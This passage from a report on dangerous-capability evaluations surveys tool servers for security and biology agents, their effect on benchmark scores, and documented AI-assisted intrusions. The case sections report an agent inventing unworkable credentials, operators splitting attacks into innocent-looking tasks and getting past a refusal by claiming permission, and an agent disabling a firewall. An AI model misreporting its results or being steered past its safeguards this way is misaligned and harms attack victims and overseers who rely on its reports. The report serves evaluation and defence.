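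Kali includes some AI tools that don't use MCP. Version 2025.3 also added Gemini CLI, Google's terminal-based agent, and llm-tools-nmap, which lets language models use Nmap. PC Perspective's *Kali Linux Gets a Second Update and Boy Does It Need It* (2026) reported that shell-gpt, another AI tool, was one of nine additions in version 2026.2. An inventory limited to MCP would miss all three, though they can give a model some of the same abilities. Kali has since released version 2026.3 with more tools, so an inventory that stops at spring 2026 is out of date.

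Anyone with a Kali machine and an internet connection can now install HexStrike AI with one command, which takes very little skill. An evaluator whose threat model includes amateurs can therefore hardly argue that these servers are too obscure or too difficult to set up. The fact that Kali includes a server does not show that the server helps a model.

Knowing that a test machine ran Kali gives evaluators little information about which tools the agent had. A machine built from version 2025.2, released in June 2025, and never updated has none of Kali's MCP servers. A newer machine may also lack them, because Kali's developers added them to the online package repository, from which users install extra software. Evaluators therefore have to install the servers before disconnecting a machine from the internet.

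The underlying programs may be missing too. Kali's guide describes installing MCP-Kali-Server on a minimal version of the system. The server started and its status appeared as "healthy", but a warning in the log listed four missing programs, including Nmap. The guide then adds those four and several more that the server can use, including Metasploit. According to the log, the automatic check had covered only the first four. A server could therefore pass its own check on a machine without Metasploit, and an agent that tried to use Metasploit through it would fail.

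Evaluators should therefore report Kali's version, the date of the last update and a list of installed packages, which takes one command to produce.

### The main servers compared

The table covers the servers discussed above. A dash in the second column means the project's page gives no first release date, so an evaluator would have to look it up in the code's history. The column on additions assumes that the agent already has a shell on a machine with the underlying program installed.

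| Server | First release or first appearance in Kali | What it wraps | What it adds to the command line | Maintenance | Licence and cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Kali-Server | April 2025; in Kali since September 2025 | The terminal of a Linux machine | Almost nothing | In Kali's library | Free to install |
| HexStrike AI | In Kali since December 2025 | Many separate security programs | Advertised help with choosing tools | Version 6.0 in Kali's library | Free to install |
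| MetasploitMCP | In Kali since March 2026 | Metasploit | Calls in a fixed format | In Kali's library | Free to install |
| Rapid7's Metasploit server | May 2026 | Metasploit's modules and records | Simpler searches, but no way to run modules in the first version | Rapid7 plans more tools | Works with the free Metasploit Framework |
| GhidraMCP (LaurieWired) | March 2025 | Ghidra | Direct calls to the decompiler and database | Works with Ghidra 12.1.4 | Free to install; Ghidra is free |
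| GhidraMCP (13bm) | – | Ghidra | 70 tools, including some for malware and embedded devices | Daily automatic check for new Ghidra versions | Apache 2.0; Ghidra is free |
| PyGhidra-MCP | – | Ghidra | Search by meaning; several functions per call | 19 releases, up to version 0.2.7 | Free to install; Ghidra is free |
| RE-MCP | – | Ghidra or IDA Pro | One interface for both suites; guided procedures for IDA | Version 3.0.3 in June 2026 | MIT and Apache 2.0; IDA Pro needs a paid licence |

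### Why stars and tool counts mislead

GitHub stars are a poor basis for a shortlist of servers, because users star a project only to bookmark it or show approval, and older projects have had longer to collect stars. In 2025, Playbooks listed MCP-Kali-Server with 168 stars. A second project called GhidraMCP, by a developer known as 13bm, has 134. The 13bm server is still the better choice for an evaluation of reverse engineering, because it gives an agent direct access to a decompiler and comes with automated tests, whereas MCP-Kali-Server mostly passes on commands that an agent in a shell could run anyway.

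Advertised tool counts are hard to compare because developers divide the same functions in different ways. Two servers that wrap Ghidra show this. The 13bm *GhidraMCP* on GitHub has 70 tools, while PyGhidra-MCP has 18 in its normal mode. The 13bm server has separate tools for decompiling a function by name and by address, whereas PyGhidra-MCP has one tool that accepts either, or a list of them. The 70 also include a tool that only checks whether the connection works.

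Still, some of the 13bm server's extra tools can emulate a function (run it in simulation) or look for certain classes of security flaw, and PyGhidra-MCP has no dedicated tool for either. An evaluator has to compare the two tool lists to find this out.

A long list also gives the model more text to process, because the host normally provides a description of every tool. If each description takes 150 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model processes text, then 70 tools take up 10,500 tokens before the agent has done any work, and 18 take up 2,700. PyGhidra-MCP's developer kept the set small for this reason. Sylve instead made only the common tools in RE-MCP visible at first and let the model search for the rest. The number of tools a model sees in RE-MCP therefore depends on a setting.

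Even recent updates can give a false impression of quality. An automated process checks daily for a new version of Ghidra, updates the 13bm server if there is one, and accepts the change when all the tests pass. This is good practice, since a new version of Ghidra could otherwise break the server, but it means a recent change does not prove that anyone has worked on the server lately.

Evaluators can learn more from a short trial than from any of these numbers. For a reverse-engineering server, they can compile a small program from source code, ask the server to decompile one of its functions, and compare the result with the original. They can then request a nonexistent function and see whether the error message would help a model correct its mistake. For a bundle, they can call once, on a practice machine, each tool that the evaluation needs, which would reveal a missing program like the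 ones in Kali's guide. They should run the trial on an isolated computer, because PyPI does not vouch for the security of the packages it distributes, and a server from an unknown developer could be malicious.

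## Scientific servers and what they add in biology and chemistry

Most security servers wrap programs that evaluators could install on a test machine themselves. Servers for biology and chemistry often connect an agent to resources that are harder to provide, such as a large public database, a trained scientific model that needs special hardware, or a laboratory robot. A biological or chemical test that gives the agent only a plain shell is therefore more likely than a similar security test to lack something important, and evaluators will have more trouble supplying it.

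### How many scientific servers there are

Stein puts 1,273 servers under scientific research and technical analysis. They make up 7% of the servers in the census, and their 8,989 tools make up 5% of the tools. Biology and chemistry are only part of this category, which also includes servers for mathematics and weather and one for Ghidra. When Stein sorted the servers by occupation instead, 880 matched jobs in the life, physical and social sciences.

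The category accounts for only 3% of downloads, but people can use remote servers without downloading them. In Smithery's figures, which include remote servers, the category made up 23% of server use between January and August 2025. That probably overstates how much science people were doing, because only 5% of Smithery use falls under the sciences when sorted by occupation. A few popular technical servers may explain most of the gap.

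Tool counts are even less informative here than for Ghidra. In *ToolUniverse*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a library of scientific tools that an agent can reach through a single MCP connection. They have since updated the paper, and by July 2026 they counted over 2,700 tools, nearly a third as many as in Stein's whole category. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Life Sciences* still gives the library's size as "600+".

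### Databases, papers and scientific software

Some scientific servers only look up papers or data. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) lists servers for searching arXiv, PubMed, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which together cover much of the scientific literature. Flotho, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *MCPmed*, built servers for three widely used databases: GEO, which holds data on gene activity; STRING, which records how proteins interact; and the UCSC Cell Browser, which displays measurements of single cells.

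Scientists designed these websites for people to explore through custom pages and interactive charts. Flotho and colleagues' servers label each of a site's functions with the relevant scientific concept, so that a model can identify what it is requesting. The `get_protein` example illustrated this simpler interface. Stein gives BioMCP as an example of a server for working through biomedical research questions.

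When a lookup server returns a reference as text, the model may change it while copying it into an answer. MCP-DBLP, a bibliography server, avoids this by writing the reference straight to a file and giving the model only the file's location. The same problem can occur with a protein sequence, a string of hundreds of letters in which one miscopied letter can make it a different protein. If the harness makes the model retype sequences between tools, some failures will be copying errors that evaluators could mistake for a lack of scientific ability.

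Other servers run calculations. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a comparison of gene activity in treated and untreated airway cells. ToolUniverse loads a table of 63,677 genes in eight samples, runs a standard statistics program and returns 4,028 genes whose activity changed. An agent with a shell could do the same if the program and the data were on its machine. ToolUniverse mostly adds a ready-made workflow that sets up the comparison correctly. It has more than 130 of these workflows, called research skills.

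ToolUniverse also offers trained models that predict, for example, how strongly a molecule binds to a protein or whether a drug might damage the liver. An agent with only a shell can write a statistics script in a few minutes, but it can't train a new scientific model in the middle of a task, so it needs access to one that is already trained. Many such models need graphics processors, so ToolUniverse lets them run on a remote computer while they appear to the agent as ordinary tools.

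(One group of tools in the library forwards the agent's question to a human expert and returns the answer. An evaluator who connects the whole library should make sure that nobody is on the other end, or the test will measure the expert as well.)

### The developers' own connectors

Anthropic and OpenAI now supply many of these tools themselves. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* announced a first set of connectors, including PubMed and Benchling, a platform where laboratories keep experimental records. Anthropic's tutorial now lists 13 connectors for research and clinical work, including ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, and Open Targets, which links genes to diseases.

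Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (30 June 2026) describes an application that has over 60 skills and connectors and draws on more than 60 scientific databases. It connects to Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict the structures of molecules, and Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. It can send large calculations to a laboratory's own computers or to a cloud service, and a separate agent checks the citations and calculations. Anyone on an individual Pro or Max plan can use it.

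OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a specialised model that only approved organisations can use. Alongside it, OpenAI released a free plugin that connects Codex, its coding agent, to more than 50 databases, literature sources and biology tools. All users can use this plugin with OpenAI's general models. WinBuzzer's *GPT-Rosalind* (2026) describes a second plugin, for analysing DNA and RNA sequencing data.

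So an attacker who can't get GPT-Rosalind can still get the plugin. If OpenAI claims that one of its general models lacks a biological capability, it should test the model with the plugin or explain why the plugin would make no difference. The EU Code's rule on expected use also supports this, since the plugin is OpenAI's own.

### What happens to scores when agents get scientific tools

ChemCrow, an early and well-known chemistry agent, had 18 tools ranging from web search to reaction prediction. Its developers tested it on only 14 tasks, mostly about making compounds. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *ChemToolAgent*, comparing their own 29-tool agent with ChemCrow and with the same language models without tools. They have since released their toolkit as ChemMCP.

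The specialised part of their test had 14 kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. These tasks used chemists' notation for writing molecules as lines of text. The general part consisted of exam questions. Gao and colleagues later tested two far stronger agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on 60 questions about biomedical databases and 70 about DNA and protein sequences. The table gives the share of correct answers without and with the tools.

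| Task | Test | OpenAI model | Anthropic model | Most likely source of any gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming molecules | Yu and colleagues | 0% → 70% | 2% → 70% | Data or computation |
| Predicting drug side effects | Yu and colleagues | 44% → 70% | 62% → 68% | Computation |
| Predicting reaction products | Yu and colleagues | 12% → 78% | 22% → 80% | Computation |
| Suggesting how to make a molecule | Yu and colleagues | 0% → 42% | 0% → 42% | Computation |
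| School and college questions | Yu and colleagues | 80.5% → 71.0% | 76.7% → 70.0% | No gain |
| College calculations | Yu and colleagues | 60.7% → 60.1% | 60.7% → 65.9% | Unclear |
| Graduate questions | Yu and colleagues | 40.5% → 33.8% | 52.3% → 45.9% | No gain |
| Biomedical databases | Gao and colleagues | 81.1% → 92.8% | 56.7% → 78.3% | Data |
| DNA and protein sequences | Gao and colleagues | 91.4% → 96.2% | 94.3% → 99.5% | Computation |

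Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. On some specialised tasks, the models could do almost nothing without the right tool, and with it they scored close to what the tool could do. A chemistry expert reviewed 102 of the GPT agent's failures on these tasks and traced over 99% to the tools, mainly to wrong predictions by neural networks. On tasks like these, the score depends almost as much on the tool's quality as on the model's.

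The tools lowered the score on the exam questions in five of the six comparisons. The expert attributed over 90% of 64 failures on the school and college questions to the model's reasoning. The model usually chose a sensible method but then made a mistake, such as overlooking a detail in the question. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and reading their output distracted the model, or that wrong outputs confused it.

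Some of the mistakes may have come from ChemToolAgent's loop rather than its tools. The loop made the model repeatedly write down a thought, choose an action and read the result, and the models without tools ran without it. A third comparison arm, with the loop but no tools, would have separated the two effects. The result also concerns models that are now two years old, and newer ones have had much more practice with tools. It is a reasonable argument for testing a model both with and without tools and keeping the better score, but a weak argument for leaving the tools out.

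ChemCrow's results in the same test show how much scores depend on which tools the evaluator picks. With GPT-4o, ChemCrow named 2% of molecules correctly, while ChemToolAgent named 70%. On drug side effects, ChemCrow scored 36%, below the bare model's 44%.

Gao and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to current models. Each pair used the same agent and model with and without ToolUniverse, and both agents are general coding assistants that can run commands. Some of the gain on database questions therefore went beyond what a capable agent could do by itself. Gao and colleagues don't state whether the agents without ToolUniverse had an open internet connection, so it is uncertain how much they could do. If they had one, the tools mainly made the data easier to reach; otherwise, the tools supplied data the agents couldn't have got.

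I trust the direction of the result more than its exact size. The gain on database questions appeared with two different models, and the Codex scores varied little over three runs. But ToolUniverse's own developers ran the test, using questions that were already public. In the Codex runs, the agent with ToolUniverse also received an instruction about using the tools, which may have helped it. Opus 4.8 refused some questions on safety grounds, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer with or without the tools. The 99.5% is presumably an average over several runs, since one mistake in a single pass through 70 questions gives 98.6%.

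The tools removed more than half of the GPT agent's mistakes on sequence questions and about nine tenths of the Claude agent's, though the gains in accuracy look small because the agents already got most questions right. Such gains can matter more in long projects. Suppose a project needs 20 such steps, mistakes are independent, and any uncorrected mistake makes the project fail. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the project with probability *p*²⁰, which is 31% at 94.3% per step and 90% at 99.5%. Real projects allow some checking, so the true difference would be smaller, but it could still be much larger than the five-point gain on single questions.

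Gao and colleagues also compared their agents with Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research, using its published scores on the same questions. Biomni scored 74.4% on databases and 81.9% on sequences. Both general agents beat it on each set when they had ToolUniverse, and on sequences they beat it even without those tools. Evaluators can't assume that a specialised agent is the strongest harness, especially if it runs on an older model.

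### What a sealed test machine leaves out

Installing tools before sealing a test machine works less well in biology than in security. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) recommends building scientific servers as thin adapters for existing research services. Copying such a server onto a sealed machine therefore doesn't copy the service it depends on.

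If evaluators can copy the database, they should record when they made the copy, because it will fall behind the original. A prediction model will run on the sealed machine only if the machine has suitable processors.

Evaluators don't need to reproduce every connector, because some would be useless to the people in the threat model. The Benchling connector uses a laboratory's existing access permissions, so it is useless to a lone amateur without an account at a laboratory that uses Benchling, though it might be very useful to a disgruntled employee there. Both could use PubMed, ChEMBL and OpenAI's free plugin.

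Working offline also keeps sensitive questions private, which matters particularly in biology. An agent in a dangerous-capability test may send revealing questions to its tools, and if the servers are remote, those questions end up in outside organisations' logs. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring the effect of live tools on harmless questions, such as those Gao and colleagues used, and running the sensitive part of the test on a sealed machine. The first measurement gives an estimate of Δ, the improvement that the missing tools could bring, but its accuracy depends on how closely the two sets of questions match. An allowance of twenty points would be plausible for a test full of database lookups but far too large for one that mostly requires a model to reason from what it knows.

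### Tools in developers' own biological tests

Developers rely heavily on question sets in biology. Two of the best known are the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe both as tests of factual knowledge and short tasks in a digital setting. But Gao and colleagues' questions came from LAB-Bench, so a model's score on it can depend strongly on the tools the model has. A developer who reports a LAB-Bench result without naming the tools omits a factor that may account for 20 points of the score.

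OpenAI's tests of GPT-Rosalind show that developers do give models tools in biology tests when they want to demonstrate how useful a model is. OpenAI says the tests covered whether the model could choose and use the right databases and software. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which include database access and work with sequences. In a separate test on unpublished RNA sequences, OpenAI ran the model in the Codex app, and the best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at prediction.

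These tests measured usefulness, and OpenAI did not present them as evidence about danger. They are still a good comparison for judging a claim that a model is unable to do something. A developer that gives a model databases, a full coding agent and ten attempts when it wants a high score should have a good reason for running a safety test of the same model with one attempt and no databases. However, OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the tools available in each test, so an outside evaluator could not reproduce the conditions from it.

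### Physical work

Growing cells and purifying DNA are physical tasks that a database can't do. They require a person or a machine under the agent's control. Interfaces for such machines are now appearing. In late August 2026, Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard, which translates the commands of different laboratory instruments into a common format, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio* ("Claude enters the laboratory"). In a trial with Carnegie Mellon University, an agent based on Opus 4.8 ran several instruments, judged its first result inadequate, and changed the experiment. The second attempt met the target without human help.

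Companies can also do the physical work to order. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had designed proteins to bind to 15 biological targets, with positive results for 14. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested the proteins, according to TecnoAndroid. The agent chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran the specialised software and improved the designs, while people controlled access and infrastructure.

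Lab work remains much slower than design. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that Divergence Labs produced about 35,000 antibody designs with Claude in a month. BigHat Biosciences, which combined Claude with automated equipment, needed ten weeks to make and test about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments. These figures describe different projects and come from companies that benefit from favorable results, but the gap is large enough to show that lab work is the bottleneck.

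Laboratory interfaces are central to evaluating a claim about OpenAI's Critical level in biology, where a model might run the equipment itself. They matter much less for a claim about novices, who are unlikely to own a robot and have to do the work by hand.

Hong and colleagues tested how much language models help people in that position. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them access to a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received only safety training and, beforehand, four hours of general training in using language models. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. Their five tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus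 from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that researchers use in gene therapy.

Only 4 of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with language models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of those without) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the data fit anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit.

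The trial is easy to overinterpret. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 arriving partway through, and today's models are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what happens when people add better software and tools to the models.

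The participants' difficulties suggest which tools might have changed the result. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with language models placed their first orders sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as those without them. A sequence tool could plausibly have prevented some of these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems such as Biomni Lab make fewer such mistakes. So an evaluator couldn't use this trial to argue that sequence tools make no difference to novices.

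Other difficulties had little to do with data or software. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells more easily from a demonstration than from text. A server that searches more databases would not have helped much with these skills. In a test of whether a model can help a novice, the estimate of Δ should therefore be higher for planning and sequence work than for steps done by hand.

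## Use of tool servers in real attacks

Under several frameworks, the tools in an evaluation depend on who might misuse the model, so evaluators need evidence of what those people use. Most of the public evidence comes from computer intrusions. For each case, evaluators need to know whether the attackers downloaded a finished server, adapted one or wrote their own. They also need to establish how far the attackers got, because news reports often don't clearly distinguish between trying a tool, using it on a real target and breaking in.

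### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) has the most detailed account of MCP being used in an attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, attributed it to the Chinese state, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

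The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited them, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data. People approved the main steps, such as the move from searching to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator spent two to ten minutes.

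Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the group's tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. The estimate doesn't measure how much the tool servers added, since Claude's share might have been similar with a plain shell.

Most of the programs were common open-source ones, such as network scanners, password crackers and suites for analysing compiled software. The group connected them with its own framework, built around several MCP servers that let Claude run commands on other machines, operate a browser, analyse code and check whether an exploit had worked. The framework also recorded progress, so a campaign could continue for days.

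Anthropic doesn't name the servers, and some may have been public. But the group built the integration itself, even though MCP-Kali-Server had been available for five months. The campaign is therefore evidence that a state group can build such a harness, but not that an off-the-shelf server made the attacks possible.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work. The operators had to spend time checking its results, and Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors can also lower an evaluation score, because an agent that wrongly concludes it has succeeded will stop and fail the task. GTG-1002's operators could tell it to try again. A harness that represents such a group should therefore be able to reject false claims, for example with a program that tests whether a password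 works.

The report can be criticised for providing little technical evidence. It doesn't name the victims or the specific tools, or include indicators of compromise, which are traces (such as server addresses) that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities and affected organisations, and it may have had good reasons to publish less. But the only evidence for the 80 to 90% estimate is Anthropic's own statement. The general design is easier to believe, because other investigators have since found attackers running similar systems.

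### Attackers' use of HexStrike

HexStrike AI, the bundle of security tools that Kali now packages, is the clearest example of a finished server that attackers have taken up. IT-Online's *AI orchestration meets real-world zero-day exploits* (2025) reported in September that people on underground channels were discussing its use against newly found flaws in Citrix network equipment within hours of HexStrike AI's release. Despite the article's title, these discussions are evidence of interest, not of an attack, but they do show that attackers can learn about a new server on the day it comes out.

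The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that APT31, a hacking group based in China, asked Google's Gemini model to analyse the results of security tests against specific American targets. One of its prompts began, "I'm a security researcher who is trialling out the hexstrike MCP tooling." Google describes the scenario as a fabrication, so it is unclear whether APT31 ran HexStrike or only mentioned it to make the request look innocent. Google disabled the accounts and reported no successful intrusion.

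The same edition describes Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers advertised it as a private AI model for writing malware. Google found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini, and that the sellers had used MCP servers to connect HexStrike and three other open-source products. Buyers get the combined system without installing anything. Google names no victims, so Xanthorox is evidence that such services are being sold, but not that attacks using them have succeeded.

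The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that an actor with suspected links to China used HexStrike against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor also used Graphiti, a memory system that kept track of what the agent had learned about the target, and Strix, a framework that finds and confirms vulnerabilities. Google doesn't report whether the actor broke in. An evaluator who tested HexStrike alone would have had a weaker harness than this actor did.

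Google also found attackers experimenting with a Claude Code skill distilled from more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases. The skill supplies expert procedure as text and needs no tool server, so an inventory of servers would not include it.

### Ready-made attack frameworks

During 2026, attackers increasingly turned to complete frameworks that come with an agent loop, prompts and tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* reports that AI systems carried out or coordinated parts of the attack in most of Anthropic's cyber cases, and that Anthropic pointed to the growing supply of public attack frameworks. Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* describes one theft from a software provider in which attackers took data belonging to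 around 200 of its customers in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic chose its cases because they were novel, so they don't show what is typical.

An attacker may not need to find a framework. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's September report in which someone used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker had already broken into a company's cloud systems, so was probably not a beginner, but the case shows how little time the integration can now take.

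At that point, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems on real targets. By November it had, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). A system called exploit_agent compared web applications before and after security updates, looked for the flaw each update had fixed, and wrote and ran an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google also found in November that attackers were using HexStrike and several similar frameworks during intrusions, and that some were experimenting with their own harnesses.

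Cairn is the best-documented case of an adapted framework. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found that Chinese-speaking attackers had used it in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. They gained access or took data at 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). The operators often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, but they had changed the public version and added a pack of exploitation skills. They also appear to have compared models, switching to a stronger one when a target proved hard to breach. Unit 42 published two indicators of compromise, so other defenders can check part of its account.

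ARTEX, released in July 2026, has spread further. The FBI warned in November that attackers had used it against organisations in many sectors. Press accounts of one attack show why attempts and break-ins should be counted separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the attackers in the same attack tried to enter 2,250 customer environments, and that the security firm Huntress had identified at least 162 as compromised.

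Accounts of attacks by Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. iAfrica reports at least nine compromises among more than 200 targets, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. Both cite the security firm CrowdStrike. The lower figure is safer to use until an evaluator has checked CrowdStrike's own account.

| Case | Tools | Reported use of MCP | How the attackers got the tools | Reported outcome |
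| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 | Common security programs | Yes | Built the integration | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
| APT31 | HexStrike | Yes | Finished, if APT31 ran it | None |
| Xanthorox | HexStrike and three other products | Yes | Joined finished products | A service for sale |
| Suspected Chinese actor, May 2026 | HexStrike, Strix and Graphiti | Yes, through HexStrike | Combined finished products | Use against two companies |
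| Cairn attackers | Cairn | No | Adapted a public version | Access or data theft at 10 of at least 19 organisations |
| Backup-service attackers | ARTEX | No | Unclear | At least 162 customers compromised |

GTG-1002 is the only case in the table that combines confirmed break-ins with MCP. The accounts of Cairn and ARTEX don't describe either as using MCP. An evaluator who searched only for MCP servers would therefore miss the tools used in some of the most successful recent attacks.

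### Gaps in the evidence

Each AI company sees mainly its own users. Anthropic acknowledges that it could observe only GTG-1002's use of Claude. Three months after Anthropic described the group's campaign, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic capabilities. Google can also draw on Mandiant, its incident-response firm. Neither company can routinely observe an attacker who runs an open model on a private machine.

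This may be a large gap. All 25 Cairn operations ran on Chinese models, 13 on Zhipu's GLM and 12 on DeepSeek's, and none used a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The FBI also found that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. A lack of reported cases involving a particular American model is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use such tools.

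Investigators also depend on attackers' mistakes. Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. More careful groups are less likely to appear in such findings. Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents in October and November. Decoys don't depend on access to any one company's model, but they can record only the attackers who interact with them.

Even complete records would not show whether tool servers improved attackers' results, because attackers don't run the same operation both with and without them. Some attackers succeed with no reported tool server. For example, Gadget's *AI hacking has crossed over* describes a single operator who breached nine Mexican government agencies with Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Real attacks can establish which tools an evaluator should consider realistic, but measuring the benefit of tool servers requires a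 controlled comparison.

### What to assume about a novice

Published accounts differ on how much these tools help beginners. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that an attacker's skill largely determines how much AI adds. Unskilled attackers could put together projects that technically worked but lacked the expertise to take them further.

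Both can be right, because a finished framework may be enough against a poorly protected target, while a beginner doesn't know what to do when the agent gets stuck. The ARTEX cases don't resolve this, because the accounts attribute them to espionage groups and criminals without establishing that any of the attackers was a beginner.

A harness that represents a novice's setup should include at least one popular security bundle and one complete framework, in the versions available on the test date. The operator should give the model a short goal and no expert hints. Evaluators can start with the default settings but should let the model change them, because a novice can ask it to fix a faulty installation. They should also include withdrawn tools that people can still get. For example, ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub in October, but copies and a paid edition remain available.

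The criminal service Xanthorox consisted of open-source products and commercial models, so evaluators could represent its customers by building something similar instead of buying the service.

### What to assume about a competent criminal

A plain shell is a realistic starting point for this actor. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in intrusions into six organisations. The article does not mention a tool server. The agent identified valuable databases and helped steal data, but it made a firewall unreachable while trying to change its settings. When Claude refused to continue in one intrusion, the operator started a new session, claimed to have permission and got the work done.

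Besides a shell, criminals can use HexStrike or ARTEX, add skills and scripts, and combine several agents. In one attack on South Korean banks, a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Evaluators should therefore test the shell and at least one adapted framework, and give someone time to correct settings that limit the agent's performance.

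Evaluators should also set generous limits on each run. The Mexican operator's agents executed 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about 156 per session, so a limit of 50 steps would be unrealistically low. Evaluators also can't assume that the cost of a long run will deter every criminal. Mandiant found that criminals who stole access to AI services sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, though not every criminal has such access.

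### What to assume about a state group

GTG-1002 built its own integration, so a harness meant to represent a state group should not omit a tool just because it has no public server. Evaluators should connect every specialist program that seems likely to matter, including those that need a paid licence, or account for any omissions in their conclusion.

The harness should also include memory that lasts for days and a person who can check results. Operators may give the agent information it would otherwise have to find. In one Cairn operation, the task came with details of the target's remote-access systems, including shared passwords. An evaluation in which the agent starts with no information and receives no help would not represent that attack.

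APT31's interest in HexStrike and Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX suggest that state groups still have reasons to use ready-made tools. Even if a group could build the same framework itself, installing a public one frees its programmers for other work.

### Who gains most from a finished server

A group that could have built the integration itself gains little from a ready-made server when attacking a single target. Among attackers who could not have built it, criminals who know how to break into systems but not how to program an agent probably gain more than beginners, some of whom will lack the skill to get much from the server.

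A finished framework can let an operator attack more targets even if the agent is no better at attacking any one of them. Suppose an operator has 40 hours a week and each attempt takes 10 hours of attention, which allows 4 attempts on different targets. If the framework cuts the attention needed to half an hour, the same operator can attack 80. With a 5% chance of success each time, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.2 to 4.

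Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume of exploitation in the Cairn attacks but not its complexity. A test that records only whether the agent solved each task would miss this change, so evaluators should also record how many minutes of human attention each run needed.

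## Whether tool servers improve results over a plain shell

In experiments so far, the benefit of a tool server has depended mostly on what it contains. Toolkits that carry out whole stages of an attack have greatly raised some models' scores. Thin wrappers seem to add little, and unneeded tools can make a model do worse.

### PentestMCP

*PentestMCP* (Ezetta and Feng, 2025) describes four MCP servers for penetration testing, or attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The servers wrap Nmap, Metasploit, the vulnerability scanner Nuclei, and curl, a standard program for sending web requests. Together they offer ten tools, seven of them for Metasploit.

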